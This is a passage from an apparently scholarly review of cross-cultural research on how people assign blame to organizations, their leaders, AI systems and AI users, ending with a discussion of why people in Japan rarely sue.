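| Chief executives' responsibility, from 0 to 10 | Two companies | Merged afterwards | One company |
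|---|---|---|---|
| American students | 5.93 | 4.96 | 7.22 |
| Japanese students | 6.93 | 8.41 | 8.22 |
| European Americans only | 5.56 | 3.91 | 6.25 |
| Asian Americans only | 5.13 | 6.14 | 8.00 |

The Japanese students treated the executives of the merged company like the heads of a single company, while the Americans treated them like the heads of two separate ones. This is the most persuasive of the three studies because the theory predicted this pattern, which a general Japanese habit of blaming executives would not produce. The theory is less able to explain why the Japanese students blamed the executives more in all three versions. That difference barely shrank when the researchers accounted for how much the students blamed the company. Zemba and colleagues concede that it came mostly from something else, perhaps from what students knew about how each country's law treats chemical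 companies.

To address that problem, the researchers compared Asian Americans with European Americans, who live under the same law. The Asian American pattern was closer to the Japanese one, which suggests that the difference does not come only from national institutions. But there were just 25 Asian Americans and 32 European Americans, about eight to eleven people per version. The researchers found a significant effect in one group and not in the other, which does not establish a significant difference between the groups. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance could plausibly explain the difference between them (p of about 0.1).

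Even the American averages are surprisingly high for a harm that nobody could have foreseen. A score of 5 meant "somewhat responsible", but the Path Model predicts little blame for people who could not have prevented the harm. Some participants may have used "responsible" to mean that the executives should compensate the residents. The Kashiwa survey checked for something like this, but the merger study did not.

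The three stories are very different, which strengthens the evidence, but one team wrote them all, and both comparisons between countries drew their Japanese students from the same university. Zemba and colleagues also doubt that proxy blame is peculiar to East Asia, since an American baseball team may fire its manager for a losing season the manager did not cause. A larger study by another team, with adults from several countries, would be a much better test than a fourth experiment of the same kind.

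### What people in three capitals thought in 1993

Larger samples exist for the first of the two steps, from surveys that predate the theory. In 1993 American, Japanese and Russian researchers surveyed random samples of residents in and around Washington (602 people), Tokyo (600) and Moscow (597). Hamilton and Sanders (1995), in *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace*, describe the four stories that everyone heard:

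- A factory under pressure to cut costs spills toxic waste into a river, and people downstream fall ill.
- A car company skips adequate testing, and a defect causes accidents.
- Researchers developing a drug fail to test properly for side effects, and some patients go blind.
- A newspaper suppresses a story about toxic waste because the local economy is weak, and birth defects later increase.

The researchers varied how much the main employee in each story was at fault, from an accident to an intentional act. They also varied whether the employee was a subordinate or a mid-level manager, and whether the employee acted alone, went along with co-workers or followed an order. In one version of the factory story, a foreman called Nick decides to dump waste in the river to save money. In another, the plant manager tells him to do it.

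In all three cities, people held employees more responsible if they were managers or had acted alone. They also excused managers less than subordinates for obeying an order or going along with the group. Rank may not fully explain this last difference, because the orders differed too. The foreman's boss told him to dump the waste, while a manager's boss told him only to do whatever he could to save money. The researchers made the manager's order vague because orders at the top of a company often are, but a vague order is a weaker excuse at any rank.

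Hamilton and Sanders report that rank and pressure from others both affected judgments of responsibility more in Tokyo and Moscow than in Washington. In *The Institutionalization of Sanctions for Wrongdoing inside Organizations*, Sanders, Yuasa and Hamilton (1998) examined whether people thought anything should be done to the employee. Following an order lowered the share who said yes by an average of 23 percentage points in Tokyo, 15 in Washington and 14 in Moscow. Going along with co-workers lowered it about half as much as following an order in Tokyo and Moscow, and hardly at all in Washington.

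People's general opinions about obedience would not have predicted this. Hamilton and Sanders report in *Corporate Crime through Citizens' Eyes* that residents of the three cities did not differ significantly in their responses to statements such as "People are always responsible for what they do, even when they are following orders." Tokyo residents disapproved of obedience in general about as much as Washington residents did, but made more allowance for it when they judged a case. Surveys that ask only about principles could easily miss such a difference.

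The surveys also asked how responsible the company was, from 0 to 100. The average was 91 in Washington, 89 in Tokyo and 60 in Moscow. The similar averages in Washington and Tokyo count against the first step of the proxy account, in which Japanese observers blame the organization more than Americans do. This evidence isn't decisive, because scores near 90 leave little room for a difference to appear, and the researchers interviewed people by telephone in Washington but face to face in Tokyo and Moscow. Still, each sample is about ten times the size of the student groups in the tainted-lunch study and much more representative of the general public, so a large Japanese tendency to blame organizations for accidents would probably have appeared here.

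In the same surveys, Sanders and Hamilton (1996), in *Distributing Responsibility for Wrongdoing Inside Corporate Hierarchies*, found that how much responsibility people assigned to the company depended on how much they assigned to the individuals inside it. In the proxy account, blame passes from the organization to its leader. Both could be true. People may blame a company because an employee was careless, then blame its new leader because they blame the company. The new leader had no part in the events, so the leader's conduct could not have made the company look worse.

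### Repairing the harm or removing the person

People who agree on who is at fault may still disagree on what should happen next. Sanders and colleagues call a sanction restorative if it repairs the harm or the relationship, for example through an apology, compensation or retraining. They call it isolating if it separates the wrongdoer from the group, as dismissal and prison do. Interviewers asked an open question about what should happen, and the researchers sorted the answers afterwards. The table shows the main answers for the factory story.

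| Among people who wanted something done | Tokyo | Moscow | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee: apology, compensation or retraining | 34% | 1% | 7% |
| Employee: demotion | 16% | 18% | 6% |
| Employee: dismissal | 6% | 28% | 25% |
| Employee: fine, prison or other specific legal penalty | 5% | 7% | 16% |
| Company: apology, compensation or other repair | 82% | 13% | 19% |
| Company: fine or other specific legal penalty | 2% | 30% | 32% |

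Results for employees were similar in the other stories. Among people who wanted something done to the employee, 34% to 36% in Tokyo gave restorative answers, compared with 6% to 10% in Washington and 1% to 4% in Moscow. These differences are large and the samples were fairly large, but most of this group in Tokyo did not propose repair, and some in Washington did.

The American team coded the answers from Washington and Tokyo, with a Japanese-born researcher handling those from Tokyo, and Russian colleagues coded the answers from Moscow. Compensation was particularly hard to classify, because a Washington resident who wants the factory to pay the victims may want to repair the harm, punish the factory, or both. The researchers tried to count doubtful American answers as restorative, so their coding probably did not create the gap between Tokyo and Washington.

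The company rows are less comparable across cities. To save time, interviewers asked about sanctions for only one party besides the employee, whichever the respondent had held most responsible. This was usually the company in Tokyo and Washington but often the boss in Moscow, so the Moscow figures for the company in the factory story come from only about 150 people.

Tokyo residents considered the company as responsible as Washington residents did, but in all four stories they were less willing to have action taken against it. Sanders and colleagues link this to a legal system that rarely treats companies as criminals, and to the Japanese custom of senior officials resigning after a serious scandal. Proxy blame could then substitute for punishing the company, since a resignation is a visible sanction that leaves the company intact. In a separate study, Zemba found that blame for an innocent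 manager rose with blame for the organization only when the organization was hard to punish. This suggests that proxy blame depends partly on which other sanctions are available, not only on how people think about groups.

Earlier surveys had also found large differences in restorative answers. For the story most like those used in 1993, 31% of respondents in Detroit recommended a restorative sanction, compared with 62% in Yokohama, 80% in Kanazawa and 24% in Moscow. These figures come from a single story, and the Moscow survey was done in 1990, about a decade after the others. The gap with Detroit is 31 points for Yokohama but 49 for Kanazawa, so the measured difference between Japan and the United States depends heavily on which Japanese city is surveyed.

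### Why Russia does not fit

Collectivism does not seem to explain the Japanese answers, because Moscow's answers did not resemble Tokyo's. Russians had lived for about 70 years under a state that taught collectivism as official doctrine, and many scholars described their society as less individualist than the American one. Yet Muscovites proposed even fewer restorative sanctions than Washington residents. They were also the most likely to want something done to the employee in every story (73% to 89%), and they gave the organization by far the least responsibility. In each story, more than 200 of them held the boss more responsible than the company, which few people did in the other two cities.

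Sanders and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of collectivism. Soviet collectivism tied each person to the state. Japanese collectivism, as they describe it, ties people to particular others, such as colleagues and customers, and sanctions that repair relationships make more sense where those ties are strong. Answers to some of the survey's background questions support this explanation. Workers in Moscow were much closer to those in Washington than to those in Tokyo in how often they met people from work privately. The share who seldom or never met their co-workers privately was 21% in Tokyo, 39% in Moscow and 45% in Washington. For supervisors, the shares were 32%, 69% and 62%.

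The explanation was at least partly after the fact, because the researchers already had the 1990 result when they planned the 1993 survey and so expected Moscow to differ from Tokyo. They were less consistent about hierarchy. Their 1995 article treated Russia as more hierarchical than the United States and found support for this in judgments of responsibility. Three years later they described Russian workplaces as low in power distance, because acting under orders was no more of an excuse in Moscow than in Washington when people judged sanctions. Two reviewers of the later article objected that the Soviet Union was egalitarian mainly in its ideology. A dimension isn't much use for predicting whom people in a country will blame if the same survey can place that country on either side of it, depending on the question.

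The Moscow survey also had problems of its own. "Company" had no good Russian equivalent in 1993, so the questionnaire used a word meaning "enterprise", which also covered state firms. About 80% of employed Muscovites in the sample worked for the state, and many respondents skipped the questions about corporate accountability, which may have seemed remote to them. Between 6% and 17% gave an answer that reflected Soviet institutions, saying that the employee should be "brought to responsibility", which meant a disciplinary hearing at work. It is hard to classify such a hearing as restorative or isolating. If both hearings and reprimands count as restorative, Moscow's restorative share for the car story is 24%, which is close to Washington's 27% but not to Tokyo's share.

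These surveys are now 33 years old, so they are poor evidence of what Russians think today. The respondents were about 41 on average and would now be in their mid-seventies, and many current Muscovites have never worked for a Soviet enterprise. The results also cover only the capital regions of the three countries. Despite their age, the surveys are a useful counterexample because they show that a society can rank as collectivist without its people excusing individuals, blaming organizations or preferring repair.

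### Companies with blurred edges

All of this research used organizations with a name, a boss and a clear boundary. Many modern companies are less clearly defined. In 2024, a container ship brought down a bridge in Baltimore and killed six people. One firm owned the ship, another operated it, and the shipping company Maersk was leasing it. Knight and Goldstein (2026) use this example in *Ambiguous Actorhood* to introduce an experiment on whether such arrangements protect companies from blame.

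In a March 2025 study, 802 American adults read a short invented news article about Fincorp, a financial company involved in illegal tax evasion. In different versions, Fincorp acted alone, through a subsidiary, or as a partner in a joint venture with a complicated structure. Participants rated how much they blamed Fincorp from 1 to 5. The average was 4.62 when it acted alone, 4.22 with the subsidiary and 3.94 with the joint venture. Fincorp received less blame in the joint venture even when the tax authority was investigating Fincorp itself, with an average of 4.09.

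When the structure was more complicated, participants also thought Fincorp had less control over the scheme and found it harder to tell who was responsible. They rated the same tax evasion as slightly less severe in the joint venture (3.85) than when Fincorp acted alone (4.11).

Knight and Goldstein conclude that complicated structures reduce blame overall instead of moving it to another party, which goes a little further than their numbers allow. The subsidiary averaged 4.31 and no party to the joint venture averaged above 3.94, so nobody attracted as much blame as Fincorp did alone, at 4.62. But participants rated each party separately instead of dividing a fixed amount of blame, and the ratings of 4.22 and 4.31 for two parties add up to much more than 4.62. It is safer to conclude only that each party faces somewhat less blame, which matters to a company worried about its own reputation.

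The lower ratings may also be partly correct. A company that shares control of a venture has less control than one acting alone, so the Path Model would predict less blame for it. To show that confusion protects companies, an experiment would need to keep Fincorp's control the same and change only how hard the structure is to understand.

The experiment did not involve AI, but the chain of companies behind an AI agent raises a similar problem. If the result carries over to the flood case, the model's developer, the agent's developer and the property firm would each attract less blame than a single company filling all three roles. The effect may be smaller, for two reasons. Tax evasion has no identifiable victim, but the flood harmed a tenant, and Knight and Goldstein suspect that people try harder to find a culprit when a particular person has suffered. Earlier research they review also found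 that the public tends to blame well-known companies for their suppliers' conduct, at least when the relationship between the two is simple. That evidence suggests that buying the agent from another company would do little to protect the property firm from blame. The model's developer may be better protected, because few tenants would know it was involved.

All 802 participants were American, so the experiment can't show whether people elsewhere would react the same way. The merger study suggests one possible difference. The Japanese students blamed executives for harm caused by a business that had since become part of their company, while the Americans largely based blame on the company's makeup when the harm began. Suppose a large technology company buys the agent's maker a month after the flood. If those patterns hold outside a classroom, the buyer's chief executive would receive more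 of the blame in Japan than in the United States.

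## Do people in different countries blame AI, its makers and its users differently?

People can blame an AI system for an accident, although it can't pay compensation or resign. How readily they blame the system rather than its maker or user may differ between countries. Most of the research comes from Western countries, but a few studies have included people in Asia. In the comparison that found the largest national difference so far, Indian participants put much more responsibility on an AI system, its programmer and its seller than participants from a group of mostly European countries did. The other comparisons found smaller differences or none.

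### Where blame for an AI system goes

The mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues examined how Americans reassign blame when they can't legally assign it to an AI system. Each participant read two of four stories, which concerned a successful scam using a voice cloned from the victim's TikTok videos, an AI system that deletes a business's files, a weight-loss plan, and a leaked manuscript. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person, and divided the fault again among the other three.

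Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI in at least one. The AI received some fault in 97 of the 389 individual judgments (25%). That share varied widely by story, from about 40% for the manuscript and 37% for the deleted files to 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. The deployer had helped cause the harm only in the first two stories, so some participants may have blamed the AI when they meant the company that ran it. One participant gave the AI 35% of the fault for deleting the files but noted that it could do so only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Another gave the AI 65% and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

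Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the fault ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Their estimates of how often this happens range from 27% to 73% of the judgments that blamed the AI. Three participants who began with the same division of fault show why the range is so wide.

| Share of fault (%) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
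|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first division | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First participant, second division | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second participant, second division | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third participant, second division | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first participant moved the AI's entire 15% to the deployer, so nothing leaked. The third moved it to the victim and the user and also reduced the deployer's share, which counts as leakage under any definition. The second is harder to classify because they scaled up the three remaining shares proportionally until they added up to 100%. In that case, 8 of the 15 points leaked if the deployer should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer answers for an employee, but none leaked if the remaining parties should keep the same proportions as before.

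By the first standard, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). By the second, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%), excluding two judgments that had no proportions to keep because they had put all the fault on the AI. The range comes from scoring the same answers against two ideas of what would be fair, not from uncertainty about what participants did. Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to either standard, though they point out that when a defendant can't pay, American courts usually divide that defendant's share among the others in proportion to their fault.

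Both percentages leave out the large majority of judgments, in which the AI received no fault. Leakage comes to 18% of all 389 judgments by the first standard and 7% by the second. Even the lower figure may include some ordinary inconsistency, because people who divide fault twice seldom give the same numbers, and a shift of just over one point could count as leakage when the AI's original share was small. The experiment had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, which would have shown how much people's answers drift anyway.

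By the first standard, blame reached the user in 48 judgments and the victim in 40, including 17 in which it reached both. Leakage to the victim is more troubling. In the flood case, a juror who blamed the agent but then had to blame someone else might decide that the tenant should have noticed the water sooner, which would reduce the tenant's compensation.

### How other parties affect blame for the user

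In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments with British and American participants. All five were based on a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. They varied how much of the plan came from the AI. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100.

| Average blame | User | AI system |
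|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and influence | 49 | 73 |

The AI received much more blame when it chose the method, but choosing the goal as well made no further difference. Users received substantial blame even when they had asked for nothing illegal. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose hacking. The AI's average blame rating was about 25, half that of the user who gave the same instruction. The person who did the hacking averaged 94.

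The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the version where the AI chose the method, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Ratings of the user fell significantly compared with the earlier version of the story, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. The new story also said the user had left the AI unsupervised, which should have increased the user's blame if it had any effect. Adding a developer made less difference in the version where the user had ordered the hacking.

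Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party changes only how people judge the other humans, but their fifth experiment casts doubt on this. It had no developer, but it split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose the method, average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although no human had joined the story. It seems more likely that people blame users less whenever a story contains more parties, human or not. Similarly, Fincorp, the company in the previous section, received less blame when it had a partner. The size of the drop in user blame is uncertain, because Carro and Lagnado compared groups recruited for separate experiments, and the later group was about eight years older on average.

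Both sets of experiments suggest that how much people blame a user depends heavily on who else could be blamed. Participants blamed users more when the AI was removed from the mock-juror study, and less when a developer was added to the bank story. National averages may therefore differ if one country's questionnaire lists only a user and another's also lists a developer, even if the people answering hold the same views.

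Familiarity with AI may also affect whom people blame. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), a study based on people's own explanations, some participants, including people who never used AI, blamed the programmer for an AI's bad behaviour. More experienced users frequently faulted the person in the story for writing poor instructions. If people in one country have used AI more, they may blame users more for that reason alone.

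### Blame for users in different countries

The largest multi-country experiment on AI-written text measured credit and blame only for the user. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, with samples that matched each country's population by age and gender. Participants read about Robin, who produces a blog post without AI, with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or with a personalized model trained on Robin's earlier writing. Robin skims the post and publishes it, and it turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

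| Extra blame when Robin used AI, compared with no AI | Standard model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Only the British differences were statistically significant. Singapore is missing because Earp and colleagues discarded answers affected by a programming error, which showed participants information about language models even when Robin had not used one.

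Averaged across the two columns, using AI added about 12 points of blame in Britain, 4 in the United States and none in China. Britain and the United States were therefore further apart than the United States and China, which doesn't fit the familiar division between East and West. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap between Britain and China is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between Britain and the United States is clear only for the personalized model. Earp and colleagues did not expect the British result and could not explain it. They had not planned to compare countries when they registered the study, so it would be sensible to wait for a second study before concluding that the British are harsher on people who use AI.

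China was another possible exception. Robin received 5.3 points more blame there for using the personalized model than the standard one. The difference was not significant in the other three countries, and it stopped being significant in China once the researchers accounted for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology.

Participants in different countries agreed more about credit than about blame. They gave Robin less credit for a helpful post written with a standard model than for one written without AI, by 19 points in Britain, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. People who use AI may therefore get less credit when things go well but no less blame when things go badly. Some participants explained why AI was no excuse, including an American who said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

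The samples differed more than their matching ages and genders suggest. The researchers excluded 23% of the people recruited in Britain and 18% in the United States for failing comprehension checks, but only 6% in China, where they used a different survey company. The interviews took place between July and September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, when many participants had little experience with such tools.

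Research on automated cars has produced more consistent findings about how people judge users, though it covers only two neighbouring countries. *Human and machine drivers* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2023) surveyed 1,657 people in China and South Korea about invented crashes, modelled on a 2018 crash in which a distracted driver and a faulty automated system were reportedly both at fault. The person in the car was either supervising the system, serving as a backup driver or riding as a passenger. The more the car did by itself, the less responsibility participants put on the person, partly because they thought the person had less control. This held in both countries, for both injuries and deaths, and whether participants rated the person's responsibility or divided responsibility among several parties. When the human and the machine both contributed to a crash, participants wanted the driver and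 the manufacturer to share responsibility.

However, people still held occupants partly responsible when the car drove itself. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 people in the same two countries. The experiments compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi after identical accidents that injured a pedestrian. None of the three was driving, but participants held the occupants of the driverless vehicles more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. Participants expected these occupants to have foreseen what could go wrong with a driverless car, even though they didn't think the occupants had more control over the driving.

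Researchers usually class both China and South Korea as collectivist, so we can learn little about individualism from the agreement between them. The British and American participants in the bank experiments also blamed the user less when the AI had more freedom to choose its actions, but still did not excuse the user completely. This only loosely supports the idea that people in all four countries judge users in a similar way, because hacking a bank is very different from hitting a pedestrian.

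### Blame for the machine

Many writers have claimed that Japanese people see robots as helpers similar to humans, while Americans see them as alien. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, tested whether such a difference affects blame. In their main experiment, a runaway train is about to kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot can stop it by opening a chute, which would kill one other miner. Participants said whether opening the chute was morally permissible, learned what the repairman or robot did, and then used a sliding scale to rate how much he or it was to blame.

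Participants blamed the robot and the repairman about equally for opening the chute (42 and 41). They blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing (24 and 14), and this pattern did not differ significantly between Japan and the United States. Among people who thought opening the chute was permissible, the gap between robot and human was just under 17 points in both countries. However, the gap was not significant by itself in the full American sample, which weakens the evidence for a shared pattern. Komatsu and colleagues mention several other American samples with a larger gap.

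The countries did differ in other ways. American participants gave more blame overall, with an average of 37, compared with 27 among Japanese participants. About half the Japanese participants thought it permissible for the robot to open the chute, and 40% thought it permissible for the repairman, while the percentages among Americans were nearly the same for both. Americans were more likely to reject the robot as a target for moral judgment (25% compared with 19%). Participants who rejected it wrote, for example, that it was "just a robot" or that its designers were to blame.

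These differences are hard to attribute to culture because the Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37. Komatsu and colleagues expected Japanese participants to reject robots less often because of how Japanese people see robots. Japanese participants credited robots with more ability to think and feel, but this didn't explain why fewer of them rejected the robot.

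American evidence is also mixed on whether people blame a machine more when they see a mind in it. Nguyen and colleagues found that mock jurors who thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel pain put hardly any more fault on the AI in the stories (correlations of about 0.1). But in experiments described in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people who saw a more human-like mind in an AI blamed it more, and they tended to give the company less of the blame when they had to divide it. The researcher sometimes made the AI seem more human by giving it a name, an age, a height and a hobby. A company that gives its AI agent a human name may therefore deflect some blame from itself, even unintentionally.

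People are also willing to blame an AI for killing on purpose. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) surveyed 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a combat aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The pilot was either a human or an AI able to make its own decisions. Participants rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general who had sent the aircraft were. Overall, they were quite willing to hold the AI responsible, and they partly excused humans who worked with it. Only about 50 people per country read each version, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference between countries.

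Some philosophers argue that a self-learning machine could do serious harm for which nobody deserves blame, because the humans could not control it and the machine is not a moral agent. Kneer and Christen designed the study to examine this problem. The philosopher John Danaher argues that people would still want someone to punish, and might choose a person who had taken every reasonable precaution. Blaming the machine instead can let off a person or company that was at fault. Danaher also warns that manufacturers could deliberately encourage people to blame the machine.

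Professional training doesn't seem to stop people from judging machines more harshly than humans. In Rachlinski's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for an accident in identical circumstances. They also treated the same injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them.

A much larger South Korean experiment should show whether the public there judges automated cars more harshly too. Cho and colleagues (2026) registered it as *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*. Each of the 6,200 participants judges six traffic accidents, dividing fault and setting damages for pain and suffering. The car that causes the accident is either driven by a human or fully automated. For 4,200 participants, the questions use legal terms such as "comparative negligence", and for the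 other 2,000 they use everyday language about responsibility. Data collection ended in March 2026, and the registry entry from the end of that month gives no results. A pilot with 300 people gave some evidence of bias against automated cars in judgments of fault but not in damages.

The full trial will have a good chance of detecting even a small bias. But it covers only South Korea, so it can't show whether people there differ from people elsewhere. Participants also divide fault only between the claimant and the defendant, so the results can't separate blame for the car's owner from blame for its manufacturer.

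### Blame for programmers and sellers

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) covers more parties than any of the other comparisons. Its participants were 302 people in India and 351 in countries of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy states. Nearly three quarters of the OECD answers came from Europe and most of the rest from North America. Participants played a drone operator on missions to rescue people or stop terrorists, with 30 seconds for each decision. A human expert advised them in one mission and an AI in another. In some versions they made the decision themselves, and in others they could step in to overrule the expert. After each mission, they rated from 1 to 7 how responsible various parties were for the outcome.

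| Average responsibility, calculated from the study's regression results | India | OECD countries |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 5.85 | 5.95 |
| The human expert | 5.10 | 4.30 |
| The AI expert | 4.49 | 2.60 |
| The AI's programmer | 4.87 | 3.56 |
| The AI's seller | 4.72 | 3.62 |

OECD and Indian participants held themselves responsible to almost the same degree, and more responsible than anyone else. OECD participants placed most of the responsibility on themselves, while Indian participants also assigned much more of it to others. The two groups' ratings of the AI's responsibility differed by almost two points, a large gap on a seven-point scale.

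In Agrawal and colleagues' regression results, Indian participants rated the human expert about 0.6 points more responsible than the AI. Their rating of the human expert was also about 0.8 points higher than OECD participants' rating. These results don't quite support either of the paper's claims, that Indian participants held the human and AI experts equally responsible and that Indian and OECD participants judged the human expert similarly.

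Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a collectivist society spread responsibility over everyone whose actions contributed to the outcome, perhaps including machines. This would fit the answers of the Tongan pupils and of the Japanese students in the tainted-lunch study. But Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how collectivist their participants were, so the explanation remains a guess.

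The two samples also differed in more than nationality. The Indian participants came from a different website, were ten years older on average and were mostly men, while most of the OECD participants were women. About 81% of the Indian participants had studied mathematics, compared with 36% of the OECD participants. The gaps for the AI, the programmer and the seller remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for website, because all the Indian participants used one and everyone else used the other.

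A habit of choosing high numbers could also explain part of the result. The similar ratings participants gave themselves don't rule this out, because they were close to 6 on a scale that ends at 7, which left little room for the habit to show. But the habit would not easily explain why the gap was more than twice as large for the AI as for the human expert. Indian participants probably did see the AI as more responsible, even if the other differences partly reflect how people use rating scales.

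### Does anyone blame the company instead of the person?

The earlier research on groups and organizations suggests that when an AI system causes harm, people in individualist countries would tend to blame the user or the overseer, while people in some collectivist countries would put relatively more blame on the company. None of these studies tests that prediction directly, and we found no other study that does.

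| Study | Countries | Parties rated | Did nationality matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earp and colleagues | US, UK, China, Singapore | User | Somewhat: using AI clearly added to blame only in the UK |
| Zhai and colleagues, 2023 | China, South Korea | Driver, manufacturer | No, for the effect of automation on human responsibility |
| Zhai and colleagues, 2024 | China, South Korea | Occupant | No, occupants of driverless cars received more responsibility in both |
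| Komatsu and colleagues | US, Japan | Robot or human worker | Yes for the overall level of blame, but not for the gap between robot and human |
| Agrawal and colleagues | India, OECD countries | Participant, human expert, AI, programmer, seller | Yes for the AI, programmer and seller, but not for the participant |

The main obstacle to answering this question is the limited set of parties that participants could blame. In the text experiment, they could blame only Robin, so participants who thought the AI company was at fault could not rate it. The war-crime study included a superior, the general who ordered the mission, but not the army as an organization. The crash survey included a company, but it compared China with South Korea, so it can't show how either differs from a more individualist country.

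Before comparing levels of blame in the robot experiment, Komatsu and colleagues excluded everyone who rejected the robot as a target for judgment, including people who blamed its designers instead. This makes sense for a study of how people judge robots, but it means that the similar blame patterns in Japan and the United States describe only people who were willing to blame the robot. The patterns don't show how many people in each country would rather blame its maker.

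The India study comes closest to a test because participants rated both a programmer and a seller. If Indian participants were especially ready to see organizations as actors, the amount by which their ratings exceeded the OECD ratings should have been larger for the seller than for the programmer. It was slightly smaller for the seller (1.10 points compared with 1.31), and smaller still after adjustment for differences between the samples (0.86 compared with 1.34). This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because a "seller" could be a large company or one salesperson, and someone who blames "the programmer" may have the programmer's employer in mind.

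No comparison between countries has yet covered a case like the flood either, in which an AI agent proposes an action and an employee approves it. The drone operators who could overrule an expert were in a similar position, and in both samples they took a great deal of responsibility for the outcome. But they were judging themselves, in a game where nobody was hurt. Their answers don't show whether Indians and Europeans would judge a stranger who clicked "approve" equally harshly, or how much either group would blame the firm that made one click the only check.

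## Does liability law follow local ideas about blame, and should it?

If people in different countries tend to blame different parties for the same harm, their laws may do so too. Legal scholars call this the mirror thesis, the idea that a country's law reflects what its people already think. Japanese students in the tainted-lunch study blamed the school almost as much as the cook, and put some blame on a principal who had done nothing. If the thesis is right, we would expect Japanese law to punish organizations and their leaders, and American law to punish the person who made the mistake. But when an organization causes a death, criminal law in the two countries does nearly the opposite. The longest debate about law and culture in Japan, however, is about why people there so rarely sue.

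### Why people in Japan rarely sue

People in Japan filed 9.8 ordinary civil suits per 10,000 residents in 1986, according to Tanase's *The Management of Disputes*. Mehra's *Blaming* (2013) reports that Americans file more than three times as many civil cases per head as people in Japan.

In 1963, the legal sociologist Takeyoshi Kawashima argued that Japanese people preferred informal settlement because they were used to relationships defined by rank and role, which fit badly with a judge applying the same rule to everyone. He expected them to sue more as the country modernized. *Taking Kawashima Seriously* describes how quickly his cultural explanation became the accepted view in Japan and abroad.

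John Haley, an American scholar of Japanese law, attacked the idea that Japanese people are averse to going to court in 1978. He pointed out that people with a real aversion would accept a worse result to avoid court, and that a low number of lawsuits doesn't show that they do. Japan's rate was also low only compared with America's, not especially so compared with those of other industrial democracies, and it had been high between the world wars. Haley thought the courts themselves put people off, because judges were few, cases were slow and remedies were weak. Lawyers were also scarce, because the state let only about 500 of some 20,000 applicants a year pass the bar exam.

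Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato agreed with Haley that culture was not the reason, but they thought Japanese courts worked well. People go to trial when they disagree about what the court will do. Suppose the tenant in the flood case expects a court to award $90,000, the property firm expects $40,000, and a trial would cost each of them $15,000. The tenant won't accept less than $75,000 and the firm won't pay more than $55,000, so they go to court. If both expect an award of $70,000, any settlement between $55,000 and $85,000 leaves both better off than a trial. Japanese judges train together, sit without civil juries and use a public formula for damages, all of which makes awards easier to predict.

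Ramseyer and Nakazato supported this with data on traffic accidents, where out-of-court settlements came close to what victims would have won in court. They argued that victims who avoided court because of the cost would have settled for less. This is good evidence against aversion to court as an explanation, but weaker evidence against cost. If the two sides split the difference, the settlement equals the expected award plus half of the defendant's trial costs minus half of the victim's, so victims settle for less than the expected award only if a trial would cost them more than it would cost the defendant. If courts were equally slow and expensive for both sides, settlements would still be close to the award.

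Tanase proposed a more political explanation, in which officials kept litigation low by building alternatives to it. He argued that a society with few lawsuits "does not come about spontaneously" but takes careful management, and his main example is the system for compensating victims of car accidents.

### What happened when litigation rose

Japan changed enough in the 1990s for researchers to test these theories against each other. Ginsburg and Hoetker (2006), in *The Unreluctant Litigant*, analysed new civil cases in the district courts of all 47 prefectures from 1986 to 2001. Annual cases rose from 111,937 to 146,113, an increase of about 25% per head. Japan also admitted more lawyers, and in 1998 it introduced faster trials and gave parties more power to obtain documents from each other.

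Because litigation attracts lawyers, a correlation between the two doesn't show that lawyers increase litigation. Ginsburg and Hoetker therefore replaced the actual numbers of lawyers and judges in each prefecture with numbers predicted from factors that should not affect lawsuits directly. One such factor was the number of legal scriveners, who do some of the same work as lawyers but did not conduct these cases. Each extra lawyer came with about two more cases a year, and each extra judge with about 21. Together, the new lawyers, the new judges and the 1998 reform accounted for about 20,000 of the 34,000 additional cases in 2001. Litigation also rose when local incomes fell, probably because more contracts and business relationships break down in hard times.

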